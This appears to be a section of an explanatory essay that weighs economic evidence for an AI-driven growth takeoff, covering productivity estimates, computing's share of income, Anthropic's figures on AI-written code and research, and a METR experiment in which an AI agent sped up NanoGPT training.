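As of July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of an AI-driven transformation. It rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. However, the method compares recent values with the level in 2010, so an indicator can be rated strong just because it continues an old trend. Both of these indicators continue old trends and show no new acceleration.

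The lab dropped one of Nordhaus's tests because it is unclear whether capital per unit of output should rise or fall on the way to a singularity. Nordhaus expected it to rise as machines multiplied. But in the fully automated economy, where $Y = AK$, capital per unit of output is $1/A$, which falls as technology, $A$, improves. So the negative result on this test is weak evidence against a singularity.

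One of the lab's own indicators measures the hardware feedback loop more directly. It is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counted across the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines produced electronics without any human labour. The share is flat or falling slightly, which suggests that automation is not yet replacing workers in hardware production. However, electronics is a much broader category than AI chips, so rapid change in a few factories could be hard to see in this data.

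Productivity is the most disputed indicator. The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, estimated that American productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the 1.4% average of the past decade, and argued that earlier investment in AI was starting to produce gains (reported in Fortune, 2026). He added that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm the trend. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives a lower estimate for 2025 of about 1.9%, just under the long-run average. Even 2.7% is normal for a good year, and in July the lab still rated productivity growth as neutral.

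### Computing's share of income

Computers' share of American business income fell from 4.3% to 3.0%, whereas Nordhaus's theory implies that information capital should take a growing share. The share fell because computers got cheaper faster than firms bought more of them. Jones sees this as a sign of weak links.

If computing got 10% cheaper every year relative to other inputs, an elasticity of about 0.85 would explain the fall in computers' share of income. If the price fell faster, the elasticity would be even closer to one. The size of the fall therefore does not by itself imply that weak links are strong. The 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use is the elasticity between tasks, not between computing and other inputs. Computers also took over new tasks during this period, which raised their share of income and hid part of the effect of cheaper computing.

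The share also limits how strong the economic loop can be today. If firms choose the cheapest mix of inputs, AI's exponent in goods production equals its share of income. Even if every computer and all software (about 2% of GDP) counted as AI labour, the exponent would be only about 0.05. With an initial labour share of 0.6, this corresponds to an automated share, $f_Y$, of 8%, which adds 0.08 to a sum that has to exceed one. Most of the 0.44 by which the software loop falls short would therefore have to come from chip research.

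Official statistics may understate AI's share, however. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (*Is Software Eating the World?*, 2026) explain that a firm renting AI through the cloud records the cost as a purchase of services, not as income from capital. The income then appears in the software industry instead of the industry that uses the AI. A few frontier companies also make most of the investment, so a rise in the total could reflect their behaviour alone. Bontadini and colleagues add that firms have to reorganise their work before they benefit from AI, which can delay any change in income shares. Their estimates still fit the weak-links view better than one of rapid replacement.

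### How much AI research AI does

Benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic's figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, show AI's share of approved code rising from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They also show the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rising from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI is also getting better at research decisions. In an internal test described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude chose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

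Anthropic published the 26% estimate in September 2026, using ratings by its own models. It is probably the best public figure of its kind, but it does not measure the automated share $f_S$ in the growth models. That share weights tasks by their original wage cost and gives the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more AI labour. The proportion of work that AI completes can be higher or lower than $f_S$.

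Suppose a team used to complete 100 projects a year, and cheap AI labour lets it add 35 small ones that nobody would have paid a person to do. AI now completes 26% of the projects, but people still do all of the original 100, and $f_S$ may be close to zero. The 26% could also be too low, because it leaves out AI's help with work that people lead. And if people have to check what AI produces, more AI labour may only increase the amount of work waiting for review. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

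Even if $f_S$ were 26%, comparing it with Davidson and colleagues' 13% threshold would be a mistake, because that threshold requires AI to do 13% of the work in every sector, including chip research. If $r$ is one, automating 26% of software research and no other work adds only 0.26 to the sum.

A better way to measure the feedback is to give AI more computing time on a research problem and see how much faster progress gets. METR did this in July 2026 with the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1% gain in speed from human contributors cost about $2,500. Cunningham and colleagues report that an AI agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. At that point, doubling its budget would have added almost nothing, even though the agent had done all the work in the run. This was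 only one agent on one small problem, and a better model might have kept making progress for longer.
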